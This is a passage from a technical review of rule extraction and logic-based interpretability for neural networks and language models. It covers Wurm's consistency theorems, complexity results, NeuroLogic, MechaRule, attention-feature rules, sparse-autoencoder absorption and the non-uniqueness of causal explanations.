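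Thrun used interval analysis in 1994 to prove that rules extracted from a network were correct, which Wurm overlooks when he also writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had attempted to verify extracted rules before. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) had also studied complexity in this area before Wurm. Wurm's correctness result is close to Sälzer and Lange's, since both concern the search for a counterexample. His treatment of consistency and exhaustiveness is more original.

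### Rules that conflict without overlapping

With 0/1 inputs and a single output node, every contradiction occurs at a particular input, where one rule requires 0 and another requires 1. Networks with continuous inputs allow another kind. Consider

- if x ≤ 0, the output is 0
- if x > 0, the output is 1

No value of x satisfies both premises, so the pairwise check with a solver would report no clash. But no ReLU network can satisfy both rules, because its output is a continuous function of its input and these rules require a jump at 0. The output can rise arbitrarily steeply, for example from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.001, but it then violates the second rule between those two points.

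Wurm proves that a gap between the premises prevents such conflicts, as long as each conclusion is possible by itself. If the second premise is x ≥ 0.1, the network ReLU(10x) − ReLU(10x − 1) satisfies both rules. Changing the conclusions can also remove the conflict. "At most 0.5" for x ≤ 0 and "above 0.5" for x > 0 are consistent, because the output 0.5 + x satisfies both. If "at most 0.5" becomes "below 0.5", the rules contradict each other again.

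Extraction methods that use cut points often produce rules whose premises touch in this way. If the two rules above are about a class label, which the network obtains by comparing several output values, a jump is normal and the rules don't conflict. If they are about the raw numerical output, they can't both be correct for the network.

### Why finitely many rules allow only a constant function

The continuity of ReLU networks also means that a network can obey a finite, consistent and exhaustive set of interval, half-space and M-of-N rules only if its output is constant. Wurm presents this as a limit on the whole idea of extracted rules, since no finite set of such rules can exactly describe a ReLU network whose output varies.

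An example with one input shows why. The network computes ReLU(x), and the rule set has a hundred rules for the range from 0 to 1, of the form

if x is between 0.30 and 0.31, the output is between 0.30 and 0.31

All hundred rules are correct. But a ReLU network can also compute a function that bends slightly inside this interval, so that the output at 0.305 is 0.3075 instead of 0.305, and is unchanged at both ends. This function still obeys every rule, so the hundred rules don't determine the network's function. Narrower intervals would leave less room for bending but would not eliminate it.

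The general proof has four steps:

1. If a ReLU network's output isn't constant, there is a region of inputs where it changes at a steady rate.
2. There are only finitely many rules, so this region contains a small box in which every premise is either true everywhere or false everywhere.
3. Any output that the network gives somewhere in the box is therefore allowed everywhere in the box.
4. Shift the inputs inside the box slightly before passing them to the network, and leave those on its boundary alone. The result is a different function that obeys the same rules, and a ReLU network can compute it.

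Wurm defines "exhaustive" for each input separately, whereas the proof assumes only that no other ReLU network function obeys the rules. For example, the rules "if x < 0, the output is 0" and "if x > 0, the output is 0" do not cover x = 0, but ReLU networks are continuous, so the output must be 0 there too. The proof covers both meanings, and I see no gap in it.

The third step works only if the rules' conclusions don't mention the input. The rule "if x ≥ 0, the output equals x" allows an output of 0.3075 at x = 0.3075 but not at x = 0.305, so any change to the function where x ≥ 0 would violate the rule. Together with "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0", it describes ReLU(x) exactly. Wurm's definition excludes such rules, because a conclusion may refer only to the output.

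Every ReLU network has a finite description of this kind, with one formula for each region of inputs that share a pattern of active nodes. According to *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), each region is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden node. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, arrange the regions in a tree. Each level tests whether one node is active, using weights that depend on the results of earlier tests, and each leaf holds the formula for its region. The number of patterns and the number of leaves can both grow exponentially with the number of nodes. An earlier conversion, in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), has the same exponential growth, and its initial list of rules includes invalid ones.

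The theorem also doesn't apply to class labels, which are what most extraction methods try to predict. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, prove that any ReLU network that picks the class with the highest output has an equivalent finite tree of half-space tests, with a fixed label at each leaf. In their example, the three output values are 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x). Two rules describe the network completely:

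- if x ≤ 0.001, the class is 1
- if x > 0.001, the class is 3

These rules are consistent and exhaustive for the labels, and the label isn't constant. The first step of Wurm's proof fails here because a label never changes gradually.

For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the size of such a tree grows only polynomially with the width of the hidden layers. But the number of inputs appears in the exponent, so the conversion is useful mainly for small control systems. Chang and colleagues tested networks with two inputs, which drove a simulated car up a hill, and networks with four, which balanced a pole on a cart. Converting a network to a tree always took less than a minute. Checking the tree instead of the network was up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole.

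The theorem also does not apply to Boolean networks, because they have finitely many inputs and no slopes. The rules "if b or c is on, o is on" and "if b and c are off, o is off" determine the small network's output for every input.

The remaining limit is on exact rules about numerical outputs. If an error of 0.01 is acceptable, a hundred interval rules can describe ReLU(x) between 0 and 1. With ten inputs, dividing each into hundredths would produce 10²⁰ boxes, so the number of rules is likely to become a problem long before the theorem does.

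### Questions about a single answer

An auditor may only want to know why the network gave a particular answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are to answer for three kinds of model with 0/1 inputs: a single threshold node (a perceptron), a ReLU network, and a decision diagram that tests no input twice on the same path.

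The node h1 is on when 3a + 2b + 2c > 4. When all three inputs are on, h1 is on, and turning off a alone is enough to switch it off. The values of a and b are a sufficient reason for h1 being on, because they contribute 5 whatever c is. If we know only that a is on, h1 is on for three of the four possible combinations of b and c.

In the table, "fast" means polynomial time.

| Question | Decision diagram | Threshold node | ReLU network |
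|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Are these values a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A #P-complete problem asks how many solutions exist, which is at least as hard as asking whether one exists. Finding a small sufficient reason in a ReLU network is hard in two ways, because one has to search for a set of input values and then prove that no choice of the remaining inputs changes the network's answer.

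For a threshold node, it is enough to rank the inputs by how much their current values support the answer and take the top k. This is why a sentence extracted from one node is easy to check, one conjunction at a time, while the same conjunction may be hard to check against a whole network. Decision diagrams do well in the table, but the times are relative to the size of the diagram, and converting a network may produce a diagram too large to use. Even for an ordinary decision tree, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete.

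The fidelity of the rule "the node is always off" over all possible inputs depends on the kind of count in the last row, so calculating it can be hard even for one node. Counting is fast if the weights are small whole numbers, for the same reason that the node's decision diagram is small. For other weights, Barceló and colleagues show that one can quickly approximate the count for a threshold node to any chosen relative error. Under standard assumptions, this isn't possible for ReLU networks. An analyst can still estimate overall fidelity well by random sampling, but will probably miss a "yes" that occurs at one input in a billion.

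These classes don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification, which treats the number of changed inputs k as a small parameter, and find that the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. The result assumes that the weights have few digits and that certain complexity classes are distinct. The researchers don't claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability, and they note that the comparison between models depends on the question.

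### Does each layer add one level of logic?

*On the Limits of Hierarchically Embedded Logic in Classical Neural Networks* (Cochran, 2025) proposes a much stricter connection between depth and logic, and uses it to explain language models' errors. Atoms are at level 0, and each higher level combines or quantifies over conditions from the level below. Each layer can supposedly add at most one level, so a network with n layers couldn't represent conditions at level n + 1.

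A network with a single hidden layer can compute any Boolean function of 0/1 inputs, however deeply nested the function's usual formula is. One way is to use a hidden node for each truth-table row ending in 1 and an output node that computes the "or" of the hidden nodes. The same holds for formulas with quantifiers over a finite set, because "for all" is then a long conjunction and "there is" a long disjunction.

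The hidden layer may have to be very wide, but sometimes a better choice of nodes avoids this. The earlier network used 45 nodes in eight layers to decide whether an odd number of 16 inputs are on, but one hidden layer of 16 nodes can do the same. The first node is on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output node adds their values with alternating signs, which gives 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one.

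Cochran argues that one layer of w nodes can't represent the condition "at least w + 1 propositions are true", because such a layer can combine at most w predicates. But a node can take as many inputs as the previous layer provides. For w = 1, one node with weight 1 on each of 20 inputs and a threshold of 1.5 computes "at least two inputs are true". The argument for deeper networks builds on this case, so it also fails.

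A network of fixed size can't compute every function of its inputs. With 20 inputs and one hidden layer of 20 threshold nodes, networks can compute at most 2⁸⁴⁰⁰ different functions, but there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ Boolean functions of 20 inputs. Adding layers can also greatly reduce the number of nodes needed, as with the sawtooth function. Cochran accepts that a network can reproduce higher levels of logic on a small enough finite set. For inputs of a fixed length, a network is therefore limited by the number and arrangement of its nodes, and no fixed number of layers corresponds to each level of logic.

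## Rules and contradictions in language models

Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text. Attention layers move information from one position to another, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately, much like the networks described so far. Both kinds of layer add their results to the vector instead of replacing it.

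*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) gives a hand-built example, which is easier to follow in a simplified version with 0s and 1s. For each position in a row of bits, the network has to decide whether an odd number of three bits are on: the position's own bit and those of its two neighbours. Every vector has a slot for each of these bits, but at the start it holds only the position's own. One attention head (a part of an attention layer with its own weights) copies in the bit on the left, and another copies in the bit on the right. If s is the sum of the three slots, the feed-forward layer then writes the answer into a fourth:

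ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)

This is 1 when s is 1 or 3, and 0 when s is 0 or 2.

An analyst could write exact sentences for this network, but each atom must now specify a position and a layer. "The left bit is on" is true or false only of a particular position, and only after attention has filled the slot. If a number is 0.8 after layer 3 and layer 4 adds −0.5, "the number is above 0.5" is true after layer 3 and false after layer 4. The statements about the two layers are different atoms, so they don't contradict each other.

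A trained model has no such labelled slots, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a vector x as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The vectors d₁, d₂, … are the same for every x, while the numbers f₁, f₂, … depend on x, and most of them are zero for any one token. Each term is called a feature, and the analyst can use "f₁ is above zero" as an atom. *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025) warns that these features are not guaranteed to be atomic, so an atom of this kind may have parts of its own.

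### NeuroLogic

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, take atoms from the nodes of a single layer and skip the layer-by-layer substitution that made DeepRED slow. Their method has five steps:

1. For every node and every class, find the threshold t with the highest purity. Purity is the share of the class's inputs for which the node is at or above t, plus the share of all other inputs for which it is below t.
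2. For each class, keep the nodes with the highest purity. The statement "this node is at or above its threshold" is a hidden predicate.
3. Record which predicates are true for each input of the class. Turn every distinct pattern into a conjunction, and join the conjunctions with ∨.
4. Use a decision tree to shorten the result.
5. Ground the predicates, which means describing them in terms of the input.

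A purity of 2 is perfect, and a node unrelated to the class scores about 1. If a node is above its threshold for 80% of sad tweets and below it for 90% of the others, its purity is 1.7. In the third step, if the inputs of a class produce the patterns 1111, 1110 and 1101 for four predicates, the three conjunctions joined by "or" simplify to p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ (p₃ ∨ p₄).

Geng and colleagues first compared NeuroLogic with ECLAIRE and a later method, CGXplain, on small networks. NeuroLogic had the highest fidelity on one of four tasks (92.0%) and was one to two percentage points behind the best method on the others. It took 1 to 17 seconds per task, while ECLAIRE took 6 to 240 and CGXplain 9 to 463. On an artificial task, NeuroLogic needed 10.8 conjunctions on average and CGXplain needed 3.6, although Geng and colleagues claim that NeuroLogic consistently gave the most concise rules.

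The main test used DistilBERT, a transformer with six layers and about 66 million parameters, already trained to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. Its accuracy was 80.59%. The predicates came from the vector of a special token at the start of each tweet, so the rules didn't need to refer to token positions. The table gives the results for four layers.

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Conjunctions for all four classes |
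|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92% | 240 |
| 4 | 66.92% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.89% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.58% | 114 |

The rules from layer 6 are almost exactly as accurate as the model, but this doesn't show that they give the same answers. Two classifiers that are each right on about 80.6% of tweets could disagree on up to 38.8% of them. Geng and colleagues don't report fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the model, for the transformer. Layer 6 is also the last layer, which is where Odense and d'Avila Garcez had found short and accurate rules in image networks. The rules show how the final vector relates to the four emotions, but not how the model produced that vector.

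Geng and colleagues ground a predicate by hiding one word of a tweet from the model. If this switches the predicate off, they record the word with a template such as "near the end" or "after the verb". For sadness, the strongest rule in the first two layers depended mostly on words like "the", "I" and "of", whereas in layer 6 it depended on "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare". In layer 1, hiding "musically" or "ly" switched off a predicate for joy in all 27 tweets where the word occurred. These tweets probably came from the video app Musical.ly, so the model may have learned to associate the app's standard text with joy.

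Hiding one word at a time can miss causes when any one of several words is enough to make a predicate true. For example, if a predicate is true whenever a tweet contains "sad" or "lost", and a tweet contains both, hiding either word leaves the predicate true, so neither counts as a cause. The method also lists words without giving a formula for how they combine.

Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic's grounded rules for sadness with EmoLex, a dictionary that labels a tweet sad if it contains any word from a fixed list. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of sad tweets found with the share of "sad" labels that are right. NeuroLogic scored 0.499 and EmoLex 0.297. EmoLex was the only baseline, and a weak one. If a quarter of the tweets were sad, labelling every tweet sad would score 0.40.

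### MechaRule

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) describes MechaRule, a program that looks for rules about the effects of changing a particular neuron. The rules predict for which inputs the change would turn a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. A "neuron" here is one coordinate of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds.

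The program first learns rules that separate the model's successes from its failures. Another language model generates candidate conditions for these rules, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200".

Next, a fast approximate method makes a shortlist of neurons, which MechaRule tests in groups. It replaces the values of all the neurons in a group with their averages and counts how many answers flip. If the test shows with enough confidence that fewer than 20% flip, both among the inputs that match the rule and among those that don't, it discards the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group in two and tests each half, until only single neurons remain. Finally, for each remaining neuron, it learns a rule that predicts which answers flip when only that neuron's value is replaced.

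The small network from the first section shows how this works and how it can fail. The six inputs for which o is on count as successes. The average value of h1 over all eight inputs is 3/8. Replacing h1 with this average turns o off for the three inputs where h1 was on, so half of the successes flip. The rule for these flips is a ∧ (b ∨ c), which is also the node sentence of h1. The same test on h2 flips the other three successes. But replacing both nodes gives 3/8 + 3/8 = 0.75, which is above the output node's threshold of 0.5, so o stays on for all six. The group appears to have no effect, and the search would discard both nodes.

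A flip rule can also differ from a node sentence. If the network contained an exact copy of h1, replacing h1 alone would never change the output, so no flip rule would apply to h1, although its node sentence would stay the same.

Sovrano and colleagues tested MechaRule on arithmetic with whole numbers below 300, using three models. In a supplementary experiment, they used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words, where one sentence may or may not follow from the other. A rule counts as good in the table if its correlation with the actual flips on held-out examples is at least 0.70 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect).

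| Task | Model | Accuracy | Neurons found | With a good rule | Right answers that flip | Wrong answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100.0% | 72.8% |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100.0% | 48.6% |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| HANS | Qwen2-7B | 61.5% | 29 | 23 | 100.0% | 48.2% |
| HANS | Qwen2-1.5B | 32.3% | 26 | 24 | 99.7% | 19.8% |

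For HANS, "neurons found" includes only those for which the program found at least one rule. The program replaces the neurons one at a time, and the last two columns give the share of answers that flip for at least one of them. For 72.8% of the errors, replacing at least one neuron flips the answer, but it isn't necessarily the same neuron each time. Nobody could therefore obtain a 72.8% improvement by switching off all 135 neurons, because they would need to know in advance which neuron to change for which question. The good rules might help with this, but Sovrano and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a model repaired this way.

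For arithmetic on Qwen2-7B, 114 neurons had a good rule on the held-out examples, but only 41 did when the program chose and scored the rules on all the data. Rules normally look better on the data used to choose them. The reversal suggests that the held-out examples were easier or too few to give a stable score, so the count of 114 may be unreliable.

The controls also suggest that the rules from the first step contribute less than one might expect. Across the six main runs, which include a task about getting past the models' refusals, 399 of the 1,749 neurons had rules that performed well on held-out examples. Dividing the inputs by similarity in the model's internal vectors, without any rules, still gave 342 such neurons, and using rules learned from shuffled labels gave 124.

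Where feasible, Sovrano and colleagues tested every shortlisted neuron individually to see how many the group search had missed. The search found 97.0% of the neurons that flipped at least half of the answers, using about 2% as many tests. It found only 66.0% of all neurons above the 20% threshold. Among neurons that corrected Qwen2-7B's arithmetic errors, it found 11 of 168. The search is good at finding neurons with large effects, but failing to find a neuron is weak evidence that the neuron doesn't matter.

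### Rules for attention

NeuroLogic avoids attention by reading a single position, and MechaRule changes only the outputs of the feed-forward layers. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extract rules for attention heads in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They represent the inputs and outputs of each head in GPT-2 small as sparse-autoencoder features, and look for the input features that activate an output feature.

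An attention head computes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions, using positive weights that add up to 1. A feature at the current position (the query) and a feature at an earlier position (the key) together determine how much weight the earlier position gets. A separate score shows whether the key feature raises or lowers the output feature.

The simplest kind of rule is a skip-gram, such as "If … then". In the first layer, one output feature switches on at the word "then" when "If" occurs earlier in the text. If several pairs of words can switch the feature on, its sentence joins them with ∨.

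Because the weights add up to 1, a word can also suppress a feature by drawing attention away from another word. Friedman and colleagues found a feature that is active at the end of a web address unless the address contains the word "twitter". Suppose the key that supports the feature contributes 1 and "twitter" contributes 0, but each "twitter" attracts twice as much attention as the supporting key. The average is then 1 with no "twitter" in the text, 1/3 with one, and 1/5 with two. If the feature needs at least 0.25, two occurrences are needed to switch it off. The same mechanism can therefore produce rules about absent words and rules about counts.

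These rules can contradict each other if the analyst extracts them separately. For example, "if '://' comes before 'com', the feature is on" and "if 'twitter' comes before 'com', the feature is off" give opposite results for any address that satisfies both premises. The head still produces a single output for such an address because it averages over the tokens. The first rule is wrong because it leaves out the exception for 'twitter'.

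With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues used the weights to narrow these down to 10,000 candidates, then ranked them by their effect on a small set of texts. Around 100 skip-grams were enough to describe a majority of the features well, although the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was fairly easy, since the positive examples were the texts that activated a feature most strongly and the negative examples were random texts that didn't activate it at all. Texts that nearly match a rule would be a harder test.

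Rules about absent words seem to be common even in the first layer, though the paper gives their share of features as over a fourth in its abstract and over a third in its introduction. To check that the suppression was real, Friedman and colleagues added copies of a suppressing word to the start of texts that activated a first-layer feature. The feature's average activity fell further with each copy. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate a feature would probably miss this, because the suppressing word is usually absent from them.

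### Features that break their own rules

In a sparse autoencoder, a feature for "cow" can be active while a feature for "mammal" is not, even though every cow is a mammal. The general feature can stay at zero because the more specific one already accounts for the token, an effect known as absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured absorption with features for the first letter of a word. In autoencoders with about 65,000 features, the absorption rate was 22–32% when 20 to 40 features were active at a time and at most 2.4% when 160 or more were.

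The autoencoder only has to reconstruct the vector. If its feature for the word "short" already supplies the part of the vector that represents an initial s, activating another feature for that letter would be redundant. An analyst who treats the inactive feature as a denial would mistakenly find a contradiction between "this is the word 'short'" and "this word doesn't start with s".

*TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds the missing rule into the features with a stack of three autoencoders: one for specific concepts such as "cow", one for classes such as "mammal", and one for still broader groups. Each higher autoencoder reads the output of the one below. During training, the program adds up the probabilities of the specific concepts in each class and trains the class with the largest total to be active.

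Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it on facts about animals and about invented people. For questions about animals, the stack identified the right concept 84.3% of the time at the lowest level, 86.9% at the middle level and 90.3% at the top. Features chosen from ordinary autoencoders were right 60.7%, 53.1% and 50.5% of the time. They also trained a single autoencoder with labels for all three levels. It identified the concepts about as well as the stack, but its levels were never consistent, while the stack's always were.

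This consistency comes mainly from the stack rather than the language model, since training made each level of the stack follow the one below, while the model's vector is the same whichever autoencoder is applied to it. A better test of the model uses questions about 24 animals left out of the autoencoders' training data. The stack assigned 63.9% of these questions to the right class, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary features, so the model's vector must have contained some information about the classes.

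*GateWatch* (2026) also uses sparse features as atoms, but combines features from several layers and tokens into readable Boolean circuits that classify what a language model is processing. These circuits need a separate atom for each combination of feature, layer and token. Two atoms about the same concept at different layers can have different truth values.

### When layers disagree

Researchers can decode an answer from a model's middle layers. One popular technique, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to a vector from one of these layers. Another trains a classifier on the vector. The decoded answer often differs from the model's final answer.

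Using NeuroLogic, Geng and colleagues learned a separate set of rules for each layer of the same model. The layer 1 rules were right on 38.92% of tweets and the layer 6 rules on 80.58%. If both figures come from the same tweets, the two sets must give different answers on at least 41.66% of them. For layers 5 and 6, the minimum disagreement is only 1.69%, but the actual figure could be much higher.

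Most of this disagreement is probably not contradiction. An early layer may favor a different answer because it has used only part of the evidence, and a middle layer may hold a correct intermediate result, such as 42 when the model is working out (17 + 25) × 2. In the tweet model, the early predicates depended largely on function words, and the words for sadness became important only later. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found a similar progression among features active on many tokens. Features in early layers mostly reflected the text's structure, those in middle layers its meaning, and those in the last layers the model's upcoming output.

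The early answer may also come from the decoder rather than the model. The layer 1 rules have to assign one of four emotions to every tweet, even if the vector contains almost no information about emotion yet. Like the mapping networks for the train images, a decoder can also extract information that the model doesn't use. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) tested this in a transformer that finds mathematical formulas for data. Classifiers could predict the output accurately from components that help produce it, but also from components that don't.

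The layer where an answer is easiest to decode is not necessarily the layer where changes affect it most. In Qwen2-7B's arithmetic, 37 of the 50 neurons that the approximate method ranked highest were in layer 27, close to the output, and none were in layers 3 or 4. But when Sovrano and colleagues replaced neurons and counted how often the answer changed, 42 of the 50 neurons with the strongest effects were in layers 3 and 4. Decoding only the late layers could therefore miss much of what the answers depend on.

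A disagreement between layers is better evidence of a contradiction if both answers concern the same question and both still affect the model's output. Suppose an early layer yields "the shop is closed" and the last layer yields "the shop is open". If the early information no longer has any effect, the model has only revised its answer. But the output might state that the shop is open and also advise the customer to come back tomorrow because it is closed. If changing the early layer's vector removes the advice but not the statement, both pieces of information are in use, and they conflict. Measuring how often decoded answers differ can't distinguish these cases, so the analyst has to intervene on the earlier layer and look at more than one output.

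### Propositional interpretability

Even then, calling it a contradiction assumes that the two internal states are claims about the shop. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence towards a proposition (for instance, that it is hot outside). Chalmers says the central challenge is "thought logging", which means building a system that records all the relevant attitudes of an AI system over time.

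Such a log would make contradictions much easier to find. A solver could check whether the beliefs recorded at one moment can all be true together. A belief that the shop is closed and a desire that it be open would not count as a conflict, because they are different attitudes. The rules extracted from language models so far don't provide such a log.

One reason is that a set of active features is not yet a proposition. Features for "dog", "man" and "bite" could be active for both "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". To tell the two sentences apart, the analyst would have to find out how the model represents who did what to whom.

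A model can represent a complete proposition without treating it as true. To process "Ann thinks the shop is closed, but it is open", a model needs to represent the shop as closed to answer questions about Ann and as open to answer questions about the shop. Both propositions may be decodable from the same vector, but the contradiction is an error only if the model treats both as true. The same applies to fiction, quotations and suppositions, which make up much of the text that language models process.

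It can also be unclear whether a state describes something or triggers an action. In the small network, h1 is on exactly when a is on and so is b or c, and its only effect is to turn on o. One could read its activity as the statement "a is on, and so is b or c", or as the instruction "turn on o". The weights and activations fit both readings equally well. The choice matters for consistency because only the statement can be false.

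*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the view that features "derive their meaning from the causal chains in which they participate", and examines how they affect the probability that a model will continue with a singular or a plural verb. This gives "plural" a testable meaning, but a feature that makes plural verbs more likely could mean either "the subject is plural" or "use a plural verb". Its other effects could help to distinguish these readings. The first would become more plausible if switching the feature on also made the model use "they" for the subject in the next sentence, or answer "more than one" when asked how many there were. If the feature changed only the verb, it would look more like an instruction to use a plural verb.

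## Whether the rules show how the network decides

The sentence o ↔ b ∨ c gives the small network's answer for all eight inputs, but it doesn't predict what happens if someone interferes with the network. If an analyst forces h1 to stay off, the output depends only on h2. It becomes ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c), so the answer changes for the three inputs with a on and at least one of b and c on. The node sentences predict this change, because o ↔ h1 ∨ h2 reduces to the sentence for h2 when h1 is false.

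The combined sentence describes only which output goes with which input, so it fits any network that computes b ∨ c. A description of the mechanism also has to specify the internal steps that lead to the output.

### Testing an explanation by intervention

Interventions can expose errors that cancel out in normal use. The 2-of-3 rule for h1, which came from averaging the weights, still gave the correct output formula, b ∨ c. But if the analyst forces h2 off, the rule predicts that o is on whenever at least two of a, b and c are on. In the real network, o stays off when only b and c are on.

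A more systematic test swaps values between runs. The analyst runs the network on one input (the source) and records the value of a node, then runs it on another input (the base) with the node held at that value. The analyst makes the same swap in the proposed explanation and compares its output with the network's. The share of source–base pairs on which the two outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

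The small network has 8 × 8 = 64 such pairs for h1, and the exact sentence matches the network on all of them. The 2-of-3 rule fails on the five pairs where only b and c are on in the source and h2 is off in the base, so its IIA is 59/64, or 92%. The cruder sentence h1 ↔ b ∨ c has an IIA of 49/64, or 77%. All three sentences lead to the right output for every input in ordinary runs.

### Many explanations for one network

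Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests of this kind identify only one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network had two hidden layers of three nodes each, small enough for an exhaustive search.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still connect the inputs to the output, and ran each one with everything else deleted. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they worked layer by layer to find readings that assign a logic gate to every node. They counted a reading as consistent if they could divide each node's values into "0" and "1" so that its gate gave the right result for the nodes feeding into it. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, or about 45,500 in all.

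A perfect circuit can be misleading, as the small network shows. If we delete h1 and the input a, the condition for h2 becomes 2b + 2c > 1, so h2 is on when b or c is on. The remaining circuit computes b ∨ c without error. But in the full network, h2 is off whenever a is on, and h1 switches on the output in those cases. Nine circuits reproduce the small network's behaviour, counting the whole network but not circuits with dead ends.

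Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for nodes that could represent the intermediate steps. They accepted a placement only if its IIA was perfect. They found 159 placements, not counting those that a more inclusive one already covered, and each formula had at least one. The causal test therefore did not establish which formula the network used or where it computed the steps.

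### How different the explanations are

Many of the explanations in these totals differ very little. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings. If we group these by which of the four inputs turn each node on, they reduce to six.

The rest of the variation concerns combinations of node values that never occur. In half of the readings, one first-layer node means "not both inputs" and another means "neither input". The second can't be on while the first is off, so the rules "the first or the second is on" and "the first is on" fit a later node equally well. An intervention that forces the missing combination might distinguish the two rules, but the consistency test doesn't include one.

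The six remaining readings come from the choice of thresholds, which also produced five different sentences for the logistic version of h1. In this circuit, the same first-layer node can mean "not both" or "neither", depending on the threshold applied to its values.

The search that started from formulas has a similar problem. In the same network, four of 56 candidate formulas had a perfect placement. Two of them were

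- ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B)
- ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B))

These are the same formula with the negations moved, and they use the same pairs of nodes with true and false swapped, so it's debatable whether they describe different algorithms. But some of the ambiguity is real, because the step A ∨ B can be placed in either of two nodes.

If the analyst keeps every node in a network of step functions with 0/1 inputs, each node has a fixed truth table, so two exact sentences describing a node in terms of the inputs can differ only in wording. The sentences can differ in meaning when the analyst leaves nodes out, chooses thresholds for graded values, or describes a node in terms of earlier nodes that can't vary independently.

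### Changes in size and training

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many small networks and varied one thing at a time:

- **Size:** As the hidden layers grew from two nodes each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the formula search.
- **Several tasks:** Networks that learned more gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, but the decrease stopped at about four gates.
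- **Longer training:** Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of formulas that fitted, but not the number of placements per formula.
- **Noise:** Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. It had no significant effect on the formula search.
- **Uneven training data:** When some inputs were much more common than others, there were more circuits and fewer readings per circuit, with more readings overall. The formula search again showed no significant effect.

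In the experiment on size, no network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so having a valid explanation doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

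Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 nodes, followed by three of three nodes. They could search only the last part, where they found 3,209 perfect circuits. They conclude that the full network has at least that many if the first part contains any valid circuit. This condition is easy to meet, since the whole first part counts as a valid circuit.

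### Accepting several explanations or adding tests

One response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. People can use an explanation that lets them predict and control the network's behaviour, even if other explanations do the same. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This is reasonable as long as the explanations give the same answers about everything the user cares about. Two readings of the XOR network may match on all four inputs but give different predictions of what would happen if someone removed a node.

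The alternative is to set stricter requirements for an explanation. Simplicity isn't enough, because it didn't narrow the explanations down to one in the experiments. Choosing the smallest circuit would also fail on the small network, where the smallest perfect circuit leaves out h1.

Méloux and colleagues think stricter forms of causal abstraction are more promising. These require an explanation to account for all the states of the network and to show that any part it leaves out has no effect. The circuit without h1 fails this test, because switching off h1 in the full network changes three answers. Another proposal is to check an explanation against several criteria, as neuroscientists do.

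It isn't clear that any of this will produce a unique explanation for a large model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why.

### Superposition

Superposition, in which many features share a smaller number of nodes, is a problem for any method that writes one sentence per node. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of methods for reverse-engineering networks, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) consider such representations the deepest obstacle in the field.

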